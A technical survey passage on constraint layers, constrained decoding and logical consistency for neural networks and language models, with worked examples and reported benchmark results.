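The semantic probabilistic layer timed out even on the small grid. In an earlier experiment of that size by Ahmed and colleagues, their layer matched the correct path exactly on 78.2% of maps. CASPER's figure is 73.9%. Ahmed and colleagues described the paths differently and had no 5-second limit, so the results don't show which layer is more accurate on small maps. CASPER's clearest advantage is that it still runs on large maps.

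Adding CASPER to an already trained network gave most of the benefit. On the small grid it raised the share of optimal paths by 18.6 percentage points, compared with 19.0 when the network was also trained with it. On the large grid the gains were 6.4 and 7.0 points, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A network trained with CASPER was about as inaccurate as the plain one once CASPER was removed. So the improvement comes from the correction and not from the network learning the rules, whereas FuXi's rain forecasts probably improved because of what the network learned.

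### Adding handwritten digits

In a second task, the network reads a number of handwritten digits and also predicts their total with a separate output. The rule is that the digits must add up to the total. Konathala and colleagues measured how often the total was right:

| Number of digits | Accuracy per digit | Total right, no layer | Layer only at inference | Layer in training and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
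| 16 | about 99% | 4.3% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| 64 | about 99% | 1.7% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| 256 | about 99% | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% |

The network was good at reading digits and very bad at predicting totals. The layer hardly changed the digits, so it probably just replaced the predicted total with their sum. If each digit is right 98.9% of the time, all 16 are right 84% of the time, which matches the table. With more digits, the totals are right somewhat more often than this calculation predicts, presumably because some errors cancel. (A correct total can therefore hide misread digits, a problem that *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) examines.)

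CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer both timed out with 16 digits, while CASPER could handle 1,024. With 1,024 digits, only 2.4% of CASPER's totals were correct, although every total equalled the sum of the digits it had predicted. CTSketch is also always consistent in this task because it adds up its predicted digits, and it got 2.3% of totals right in almost the same training time.

With 256 digits, one pass through the training data took 62 seconds using the projection shortcut and 815 seconds using a general-purpose solver for the exact projection. The solver version timed out at 1,024 digits.

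A related task is to add two long numbers, with the rule covering every digit of the result. On 100-digit numbers, CASPER got 13.8% of the results right and DeepSoftLog got 28.0%. Konathala and colleagues attribute DeepSoftLog's lead to a hand-designed procedure for carrying digits, which does not apply directly to their other addition task.

### Sudoku

The Sudoku experiment used 10,000 boards, each with about 36 clues given as pictures of handwritten digits. One network reads the clues, a second fills in the board, and a third deletes the digits that look unreliable. A conventional logic program then completes the board. Konathala and colleagues applied CASPER to the output of the second network.

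Compiling the rules for the whole Sudoku board was impractical because every cell shares a rule with 20 others. Instead, the rule against repeated digits was enforced separately for each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. This does not guarantee a valid board, since each cell belongs to a row, a column and a box, and correcting it for one can break the rule for another.

The layer helped most where nothing else was enforcing the rules. Right after the second network, 66.0% of boards were completely right with CASPER, 25.2% with CTSketch and 18.9% with another approximate method, A-NeSI. The logic program then closed much of this gap, and at the end of the process CASPER had 84.7% of boards right and CTSketch had 81.0%. The results were similar when a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-14B, filled in the boards, with final scores of 81.8% for CASPER and 80.0% for CTSketch.

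### Valid answers that are wrong

On the large Warcraft maps, every path from CASPER was valid, but about 88% were not the lowest-cost path. Of all the paths, 40.5% cost at most 10% more than the lowest-cost one. Because every path is valid, a user can no longer tell good paths from bad ones by checking validity alone.

That check was informative for the plain network. Only 6.4% of its paths were valid, but 5.1% of all its paths were optimal, so a valid path had about an 80% chance of being the cheapest. With CASPER the chance is 12%. The layer more than doubled the number of optimal paths, but it also replaced obvious failures with ones that look plausible. Konathala and colleagues warn that errors may go unnoticed when every output looks valid, and that the layer enforces a mistaken rule just as reliably as a correct one. A user could recover some of the lost information by recording which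 outputs the layer changed.

Better enforcement would probably not find many more of the optimal paths. In a variant of the experiment, the network predicted a position for each step, and about 7% of its paths on the large maps were optimal. Konathala and colleagues then searched for the best path according to the same network's probabilities, considering only paths that go right or down, and found the optimal path on 6.3% of maps. The network's predictions were in roughly the right region but didn't identify the best of several neighbouring routes, and the rules can't correct this because they don't rank valid paths.

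Alternatively, the network can predict the cost of each square, and a conventional shortest-path program can then find the path. Konathala and colleagues call this a strong option for the task but leave it out of their comparison because the program does the optimisation and the network only learns the costs.

How much a rule helps with correctness depends on how many outputs it allows. A large map has an enormous number of valid paths, but a proper Sudoku has only one solution. If the network reads every clue correctly, any valid board that keeps those clues is the right one. If it misreads a clue and the board keeps the mistake, the board is wrong even if it obeys every rule.

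## Enforcing constraints on generated text

A text is also a series of labels, one token for each position, so a rule about texts defines a feasible set, as the rules of Sudoku do. But a text has no fixed length, and a language model picks each token before it has computed anything about the later ones. Most methods therefore enforce the rule one token at a time, which is fast but changes the relative probabilities of the valid texts.

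### Masking with a grammar

The constraint is usually a context-free grammar, a list of replacement rules that generates every valid string. For example, "a sum is a number, or a sum followed by + and a number" generates 3, 3+5 and 3+5+12. Grammars can describe data formats such as JSON and most of the syntax of programming languages.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes masking with a grammar. At each step, a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The program masks all other tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and picks a token. For example, a JSON object has to start with an opening brace, so every token that doesn't start with one gets probability zero at the first step. Masking is common in commercial products, including OpenAI's API, according to *Mitigating Bias in Locally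 Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026).

The guarantee requires the parser to allow a token only if at least one valid text continues from it. Otherwise, the model can reach a point where no next token is valid. The model also has to finish within the length limit, since a text cut off there is usually invalid.

Tokens also cause difficulty because they don't line up with the words of the grammar, and one token may contain half a keyword. Bouayad (2026), in *Weave of Formal Thought*, points out that common masking tools only approximate the set of allowed fragments and can't handle rules such as Python's indentation. His engine tracks every possible reading of an unfinished word and allows a token if it leaves at least one reading possible.

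### Conditioning is a projection

Ideally, a constraint would remove the invalid texts and leave the model's preferences among the valid ones unchanged. If P(w) is the model's probability for a complete text w, and C is the total probability of all valid texts, this means

Q(w) = P(w)/C if w is valid, and 0 otherwise.

This is called conditioning the model on validity, and it is the same formula as in the semantic probabilistic layer. It is a projection under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for relative entropy. The divergence of a distribution q from P is

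KL(q‖P) = sum over w of q(w) · log(q(w)/P(w)).

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose q gives probability only to valid texts. For those texts P(w) = C · Q(w), so

KL(q‖P) = sum of q(w) · log(q(w)/(C · Q(w))) = KL(q‖Q) − log C.

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it reaches its minimum of zero when q = Q. So among all distributions over valid texts, Q has the smallest divergence from the model. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to compare how far sampling methods are from Q, since C is hard to compute but is the same for every method.

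The simplest way to sample from Q is rejection sampling, which generates complete texts without a mask until one is valid. This can take a long time. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 files matched the grammar.

### Why masking gives a different answer

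Suppose a text can start with token A, with probability 0.9, or token B, with probability 0.1. The model then produces a valid text 10% of the time after A and every time after B. For simplicity, assume each starting token has only one valid ending.

The valid text starting with A has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the one starting with B has probability 0.1. Conditioning on validity divides both by their sum, 0.19, so A gets 47% and B gets 53%. Masking allows both first tokens, because each can lead to a valid text, so A is still picked 90% of the time. After A, masking forces the one valid ending, which has only a 10% probability under the model.

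With natural logarithms, the conditioned distribution has a divergence of 1.66 from the model, and the masked one has 2.07. Masking projects each next-token distribution onto the allowed tokens separately, which is not the same as projecting the distribution over complete texts. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) therefore calls the result "locally projected".

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for picking the next token v after the text so far, y:

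probability of v = p(v | y) · h(yv)/h(y),

where p(v | y) is the model's ordinary probability and h is the probability that the model, left to itself, would finish with a valid text. In the example, h is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Masking replaces both values with 1. Computing h exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there is no shortcut, because the network's probability for each token depends on all the earlier ones.

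The difference can be large. Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, which it produces about 90% of the time. They imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended with a 1, because the model often began with 0 and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

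### Repairing the distribution

Park and colleagues call sampling from Q "grammar-aligned decoding", and their method for it is ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures). ASAp starts as ordinary masking, with h estimated as 1 for every token that can lead to a valid text. After each text, it adds up the probability that the mask removed and lowers its estimates to match. In the A/B example, after one text starting with A, the estimate of h for A falls to 0.1, the correct value, and from then on the method picks A 47% of the time.

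Real grammars have far more dead ends. The estimates are never too low and provably approach the true values, but on some problems they barely improved after 2,000 generated texts. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method has to discover each error separately, so it becomes about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many possible errors.

Another approach is to generate several texts with masking and reweight them. Suppose 1,000 masked texts include 900 that start with A and 100 that start with B. Each text gets a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by its probability under masking, which is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 for A and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for B. The weights add up to 90 for A and 100 for B, so picking a text in proportion to its weight gives A 47% of the time. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses sequential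 Monte Carlo, which applies such weights while the texts are still being generated. The result is only approximate with a limited number of texts, and the model has to generate all of them to produce one.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead revise a single text. They generate it with masking, cut it off at a random point and write a new ending, again with masking. They then take the ratio of the new version's weight to the old one's, using the weights just described and adjusting for where the cuts can fall. If the ratio is at least 1, they always accept the new version. Otherwise they accept it with a probability equal to the ratio. In the A/B example, if each revision starts from scratch, the method always accepts a change from A to B and accepts a change from B to A 10% of the time. The share of A falls from 90% to 62% after five revisions and 53% after ten. Every version satisfies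 the constraint, so one can stop after any revision.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, learn the correction in advance. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 texts without a mask and record which ones are valid. They then train a small model to estimate h from the candidate token and the state of the parser. During generation, their method, SHIM, multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. The mask still guarantees validity, so a bad estimate can only distort the probabilities.

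They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short expressions about binary numbers. These are averages over the grammars:

| Method | KL divergence between Q and the method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 texts | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

The limit of 100 texts puts ASAp at a disadvantage, but the limit was set because ASAp is slow. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one text, while SHIM took three or four seconds. SHIM's advantage is less certain on such queries, since Özgü and colleagues tried only four and plain masking was the most accurate on one of them. Their measurements also cover only valid texts that the unmasked model wrote in 1,000 attempts, so they give little information about rare valid texts.

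*GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the model. It applies the mask during reinforcement learning and rewards complete texts, so the model learns which choices lead to good results under masking. The aim is to improve the outputs rather than to match the original model's distribution.

### Does a format make answers worse?

Sampling more faithfully from Q does not always give more correct answers. Park and colleagues had Mistral-7B write small programs, with 2,000 attempts per problem. On one problem, ASAp returned a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times, because ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the most probable output. On problems that both methods could solve, ASAp was correct 38% more often than masking when the problem involved binary numbers and 73% less often when it involved text strings.

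Conditioning preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs, so if a wrong program is the most likely valid one, exact sampling will return it most often. The bias of masking can happen to favor the right answer, as it may have done on the second problem.

A format could also hurt reasoning more directly, by leaving no room for it. If the grammar accepts only a number, the model has to start its answer with the first token and can't write out intermediate steps. A grammar that allows free text before the number avoids this and still guarantees that a program can find the answer. This harm would come from the choice of grammar, and sampling from Q would not prevent it, because Q also excludes every text with intermediate steps. The experiments above don't measure this effect, since they compare sampling methods under the same grammar.

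### Relations between the parts of a text

A grammar can ensure that every entry in an itinerary has a city and a day, but it can't easily ensure that the days add up to the required total. *FactorSpec* (Su, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 999 trip-planning problems with three to seven cities. With only the syntax enforced, 10% of the model's itineraries satisfied all the requirements. This rose to 14% with retries in which the model was told which requirement it had broken. The model also solved only a minority of the problems when it reasoned for thousands of tokens first.

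FactorSpec treats the fields as variables with a limited number of values and turns each relation into a table of allowed combinations. Before each field, it computes which values can still lead to a complete valid record and masks the others. In the paper's example, a traveller starts in Rome on day 1, stays two days, and has to follow a given table of roads. The table allows only Oslo next, the two-day stay puts the arrival on day 3, and the last stop must be Lima on day 6. Because the relations determine the rest of the text, the program can propose many tokens at once, which saves time.

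The check has to consider all the relations together. Checking each relation separately took less computation but left between 12% and 64% of planning records incomplete, because the model reached a point where no allowed value remained. As with the Warcraft maps, the amount of computation depends on how the rules are written. For seven cities, writing "no city twice" as a single table produced tables with up to 22.2 million entries, while an equivalent chain of smaller tables needed at most 8,575.

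Every finished record obeys the declared relations, and Su and colleagues report up to 13.9 times as many valid planning records per second of computing time as with syntax constraints alone. But they note that their method samples from the masked distribution, not from Q. It also guarantees only that records agree with the table supplied with the problem, which lists a road from Oslo to Lima although none exists.

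### Constraints on what a program means

In a programming language, fixed rules define what each text means, so a constraint can apply to the meaning as well as the form. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the request "Generate a sum of odd integers whose total is even". Suppose the model has written "1+2". The next token can't be "+", because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It can be another "2", because the text might continue to "1+221", whose total is 222.

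To find this out, ChopChop has to reason about every possible continuation at once:

1. It works out how the unfinished text could divide into words. In "1+2", the second number is either complete or the beginning of a longer one.
2. It builds a description of all programs that could result. There are infinitely many, but the description is finite because it can refer back to itself, as the grammar rule for sums does.
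3. It applies functions supplied by the user, called pruners, that remove programs which break the constraint. One pruner here removes sums with even numbers, and the other removes sums with odd totals.
4. It checks whether any program remains. If none does, it forbids the token.

The question of whether at least one valid program remains is called realisability. No algorithm can answer it for every constraint, even if checking a finished program is easy. Pruners may therefore return an approximation of the set of valid programs.

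Nagy and colleagues apply the method to two tasks. In one, the model has to write well-typed programs in a subset of TypeScript, where each operation receives the kind of data it expects. The check must again allow for possible continuations. Adding a number to a piece of text may be an error, but "1 + myString" can still become "1 + myString.length", which adds two numbers. In the other task, the model has to write a program equivalent to a given reference program under a fixed set of rewriting rules. On both tasks, they report more valid programs than with no constraint or with a grammar alone, in slightly more time. In the second task, if the reference program has a fault, an equivalent program will have it too.

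Some properties depend on the values variables take when the program runs. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function that allocates memory and stores 16 divided by num there. The function fails if no memory is available or if num is zero. Later code cannot repair the failure, so the constraint has to forbid the division until the program has ruled out zero, for instance with an "if".

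AGDecode attaches information to each part of the program, such as its type or the list of variables defined so far, and leaves holes for the parts the model has not yet written. It translates the language's rules into logical formulas about this information and uses an automatic solver to check whether any way of filling the holes satisfies them. If the model has written "str foo =" in a small example language, the hole after the equals sign can still be filled with a string. If the model then writes 5, nothing can make the declaration valid.

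A solver can return yes, no or "unknown". Maghera and colleagues prove that their method allows exactly the right tokens if the solver always returns a correct yes or no. When it returns "unknown", the method can either reject the token, which is safe but may exclude valid programs, or continue and query the solver again when there is more code to examine. They tested the method on C programs, enforcing rules against null pointers, division by zero and uninitialised variables, and report a modest slowdown.

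### Projecting a whole draft during generation

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of blanks or random tokens and revise it over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. At each step they produce a probability distribution for every position, so a constraint can apply to a draft of the whole text.

Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, project this draft after each step. If x is the model's list of distributions, one for each position, they look for

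the y for which KL(x‖y) is smallest, where the most probable tokens under y form a valid text.

Like CASPER, this constrains which tokens are chosen, not which have non-zero probability. The divergence takes its arguments in the reverse of the order used above, so a distribution that gave zero probability to every invalid text would be infinitely far from any model that gives some of them positive probability.

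The search uses gradients. A penalty measures how badly the draft breaks the rule, and the program increases the penalty's weight until the draft satisfies the rule. Picking the most probable token has no useful gradient, so the program uses a smooth approximation. A theorem shows that the search converges, but it assumes that every point close enough to the feasible set has a single nearest point in the set. A rule computed by a neural network may not define such a set.

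Cardei and colleagues tested the method with small models of 110 to 169 million parameters. One task was to continue toxic prompts without exceeding a toxicity score from a trained classifier. The others were to count letters in a word and to write a sentence with a given word in a given position, such as third from last. They evaluated the text by its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model (lower is better), and by coherence ratings from a language model.

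| Task | Method | Rule broken | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity at most 0.25 | Base model | 32.1% | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| | With projection | 0% | 61.6 | 20.2 |
| Counting letters | Base model | 54.5% | 16.9 | 61.2 |
| | With projection | 0% | 17.9 | 60.4 |
| Word position | Base model | 97.5% | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| | With projection | 0% | 26.6 | 65.1 |

The projection removed every violation, but the text became less fluent, as measured by perplexity, on all three tasks. The toxicity results are weak evidence about how the method would perform on useful text, because the base model was already barely coherent (GPT-2, at about the same size, scored 42.7). A text with a low toxicity score may still be harmful, since the classifier can be wrong.

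Enforcing one property can also break another. In another test, the model wrote formulas for molecules under a constraint that limited how hard the molecules would be to synthesise. Under the strictest limit, the number of chemically valid molecules fell from 895 to 353.

At each step, a diffusion model can be conditioned exactly on a rule that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading the text once. Because the model predicts each position independently within a step, a program can add up the probabilities of all valid texts by keeping one running total per state. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that this sampling follows the conditioned distribution exactly. The proof covers only the predictions of a single step, so the distribution over finished texts need not equal Q.

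### What a program can check from the text alone

A program can check some properties of a text using only the text and a fixed rule, such as whether it is valid JSON or whether its third-to-last word is "mankind". It can count how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" the same way. It can also check whether some statements in a formal language are true. For example, it can confirm "5 + 7 = 12" from the rules of arithmetic, without any information about the world.

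Whether a computer program without input ever stops depends only on its code and the rules of its language, but Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can decide this for every program. To guarantee that generated programs stop, an enforceable constraint must therefore also rule out some programs that would stop, for example by allowing only loops with a fixed number of iterations.

Other checks need something besides the text. Checking the itinerary requires a table of roads, program equivalence a reference program, and the toxicity limit a classifier. One can also check names or facts against a knowledge base as the model writes them. The result of each check depends on whether this additional material is correct.

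The rules of a programming language also don't specify what the numbers in a program stand for. If a function returns 0.19 as a country's sales tax rate but the actual rate is 0.2, the function can still be well typed and free of every error that AGDecode excludes.

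## Making answers and probabilities logically consistent

A language model can give well-formed answers that contradict each other. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022), the question-answering model Macaw answers yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?". Masking can't prevent this because each answer is valid text on its own. A program has to collect the answers and correct them together, as with the labels of a drawn shape.

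### Flipping the cheapest answers

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) is an early system of this kind. It stores each of Macaw's yes/no answers with a confidence between 0 and 1. Rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" also have weights. A solver then looks for the set of answers that minimizes the total confidence of the answers it flips plus the total weight of the rules that the final answers break. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem.

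In one case, Macaw answered that a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9 for tree, 0.9 for plant and 0.7 for vertebrate, and that "every tree is a plant" and "no plant is a vertebrate" each have a weight of 1. (These numbers are invented.) The main options are:

| Answers flipped | Cost of flips | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
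| Vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Plant | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Plant and tree | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The solver correctly flips "vertebrate". If the weight of "no plant is a vertebrate" were only 0.5, the solver would leave the contradiction in place because that would incur the smallest penalty. The constraint is therefore soft, although the penalty applies when the system answers rather than during training. If the rules had infinite weight, the same procedure would be a projection, with distance measured as the total confidence of the flipped answers.

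Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 labelled facts about 85 animals and plants. Of their 2,612 rules, 1,836 were implications and the rest stated that two categories are mutually exclusive. Most of the rules came from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. They measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy, where a rule applies only if its condition is true according to the answers. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and the F1 score from 69.3 to 85.8.

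Macaw made the kind of errors that such rules catch well. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted the statement that a poodle is a bathroom.

The researchers' labelling method also helped. They labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied, and inferred the rest from the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforces, so the "correct" answers obeyed these rules almost by construction. Because the rules were approximations, part of the gain in measured accuracy may reflect agreement with the rules rather than with what is actually true.

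The solver also made some answers worse. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several rules were weak evidence that an animal with these properties is a cat. Their combined weight led the solver to change the answer to "a rat is a cat".

Kassner and colleagues also tried adding Macaw's earlier answers to new questions. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the question included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. Using this method together with the solver gave an F1 score of 86.6 and a consistency of 97.0%. The method can also spread errors. When the question included Macaw's earlier answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

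### Where the rules come from

Collecting rules by hand is slow, and rules about animals don't help with questions about capitals. Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, estimates the rules with a second network, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In their example, a model's most probable answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi. The second network detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the first answer to Kabul, the model's next most probable answer.

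On the BeliefBank data, the estimated rules gave more accurate answers than the hand-collected ones, but the hand-collected rules gave more consistent answers with the smaller of two Macaw models. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better here than rigidly following the given rules.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) went further and had the model supply the rules. Its system, REFLEX, prompts a model to explain why each possible answer might be true, then to say whether it accepts those reasons, and repeats this for the reasons themselves. When asked whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth, the model accepted both answers. Its reasons for the giraffe were that giraffes are mammals and mammals give live birth, while its reasons for the spider included "a spider is a rodent". The solver then rejected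 the claim about spiders.

REFLEX builds a network of more than 350 statements for an average question. Nearly all its rules have finite weights, even the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The exception is the rule that at least one of the offered answers must be chosen.

The table compares the systems. Accuracy is the F1 score in the first three rows and the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly in the others.

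| System and test | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | 72.5 | 96.0 | 69.3 | 85.8 |
| ConCoRD, estimated rules | 83.5 | 92.0 | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| ConCoRD, hand-collected rules | 83.5 | 93.4 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

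One can't rank BeliefBank and ConCoRD from these figures, because the two papers report different starting scores for Macaw on nearly the same data. Unlike BeliefBank, REFLEX hardly changed accuracy, even though it removed most of the contradictions. A likely reason is that REFLEX used only the model's own statements, while BeliefBank's rules added outside knowledge about animals.

Making a model's answers consistent can turn a right answer into a wrong one when related statements it labels true are false. The model in REFLEX labeled two false statements true: that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir, and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. It correctly labeled false the claim that river deltas could always provide fresh water. Because these three answers are inconsistent and the model had high confidence in the two wrong ones, the solver kept those and flipped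 the right one.

### Training a model to be consistent

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) puts the rules into the training loss, so no solver has to run afterwards. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers obey a rule. Suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 and "mortal" 0.3. Only the combination "flower but not mortal" breaks the rule. If we treat the answers as independent, that combination has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the rule holds with probability 0.37.

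Raising "mortal" to 0.9 would increase the probability of satisfying the constraint to 0.91. Lowering "flower" to 0.1 instead would increase it to 0.93, so the model can reduce its loss more by assigning a low probability to the true statement that a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone and colleagues note that the loss can hinder factual accuracy in this way, and they address the problem by adding known facts to the constraint. If "a daffodil is a flower" is included, the only permitted combination is "flower and mortal".

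Trained on facts about seven entities, their model reached an F1 score of 0.96 and a consistency of 0.99 on BeliefBank's 85 other entities. ConCoRD scored 0.91 on both measures. A model trained the ordinary way on the same seven entities had an F1 score of only 0.03, because about 90% of the facts were false and it learned to reject almost everything. When both methods trained on 75% of a larger set of facts, they were equally consistent and ordinary training was slightly more accurate, so rules seem to help most when facts are scarce.

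### Recent systems

Newer systems apply the same idea to longer series of questions. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (April 2026), a language model translates each of its answers into logic, and a solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a set of conflicting statements and the system repairs them. The logical language is deliberately simple to reduce translation errors. The solver checks only the translation, so an error there could hide a contradiction or create one.

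*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) allows the answer "Unknown". If a claim is true, its negation must be false, and if the claim is unknown, so is its negation. The system shows the model its earlier answers to the claim and its negation, then asks for a final label that follows from the given story. Answering "Unknown" to every question would satisfy the consistency rule alone.

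*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) breaks compound answers such as "A and B" into their parts and combines judgments of the parts by explicit rules. According to the paper, this improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the judgments of the parts are correct.

### Coherent probabilities

Consistency guarantees lower error for probabilities but not for yes/no answers. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0.5. No probability distribution gives these two numbers, because they sum to 1.2 instead of 1. A set of probabilities is coherent if some distribution over the possible worlds produces all of them. Here there are two possible worlds, one where A is true and the correct values are (1, 0), and one where A is false and they are (0, 1). The coherent forecasts form the line segment between these two points.

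The same holds for any finite list of statements. Each possible world is a list of ones and zeros, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists. The set of coherent forecasts is convex and contains every possible world, including the actual one. Projecting an incoherent forecast onto this set therefore reduces the squared error no matter which statements are true, by the inequality for convex sets.

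In the example, projection subtracts 0.1 from each probability, giving 0.6 and 0.4. The squared errors are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If A is true | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| If A is false | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The error falls by 0.02 in both cases.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti established this result for squared error, and the philosopher James Joyce used a more general version in 1998 to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd and colleagues, 2007) extended it to other proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It proves that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible world, and that no other forecast does at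 least as well as a coherent one in every world. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that do not assume, as Predd and colleagues did, that the total score is a sum over the statements.

The best correction depends on the scoring rule. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which each rule has exactly one nearest coherent forecast. If a model assigns 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, a logarithmic rule changes these to about 0.604 and 0.396, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 under squared error.

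The theorem compares an incoherent forecast with one particular coherent forecast, not with every coherent forecast. If A is true, the coherent forecast of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for "not A" has a squared error of 1.62, almost five times that of the incoherent forecast in the example. As with any false constraint, the guarantee also fails if the logical relations are wrong, for instance if ConCoRD's second network labels two true statements as contradictory.

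### Why yes/no answers have no such guarantee

Removing a contradiction between yes/no beliefs can make them worse on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) shows this with a lottery. Suppose exactly one of 100 tickets wins, and someone believes of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs contradict the rule that one ticket wins.

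If each true belief scores 1 and each false one scores −10, the 99 true beliefs and one false one total 89. Giving up the belief about one ticket restores consistency, but it lowers the total to 88 unless that ticket is the winner, in which case the total rises to 99. The chance of that is 1%, so the inconsistent beliefs have the higher expected score.

Probabilities avoid the problem, because giving every ticket a 99% chance of losing is coherent. Yes/no answers have no intermediate values, so the solvers in BeliefBank and REFLEX have to flip them, and each flip can make a right answer wrong.

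### How coherent are language models' forecasts?

Coherence is easy to test because you don't have to wait for the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to models that estimated the probability of future events. One check is that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. Another is that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of P and Q. They counted only violations at least as serious as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from forecasting websites and 52% of those from news articles.

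Models that did better on some checks also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between violations of the conditional-probability check and squared error was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so violations of that check did not reliably predict accuracy. Some of the correlation is presumably because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

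Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting the forecasts. Their program generates a related question, such as the negation, gets both probabilities from GPT-4o-mini, and returns a corrected probability for the original question. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns the total error over all the related statements. In the earlier example, if A is true, the correction raises the squared error for A from 0.09 to 0.16 and lowers the error for "not A" from 0.25 to 0.16. In that case, a program that reports only the forecast for A becomes less accurate.

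A forecaster can also pass several checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation check and two others. That strategy fails the conditional-probability check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, so using a wider range of checks makes it harder to pass them all without knowledge.

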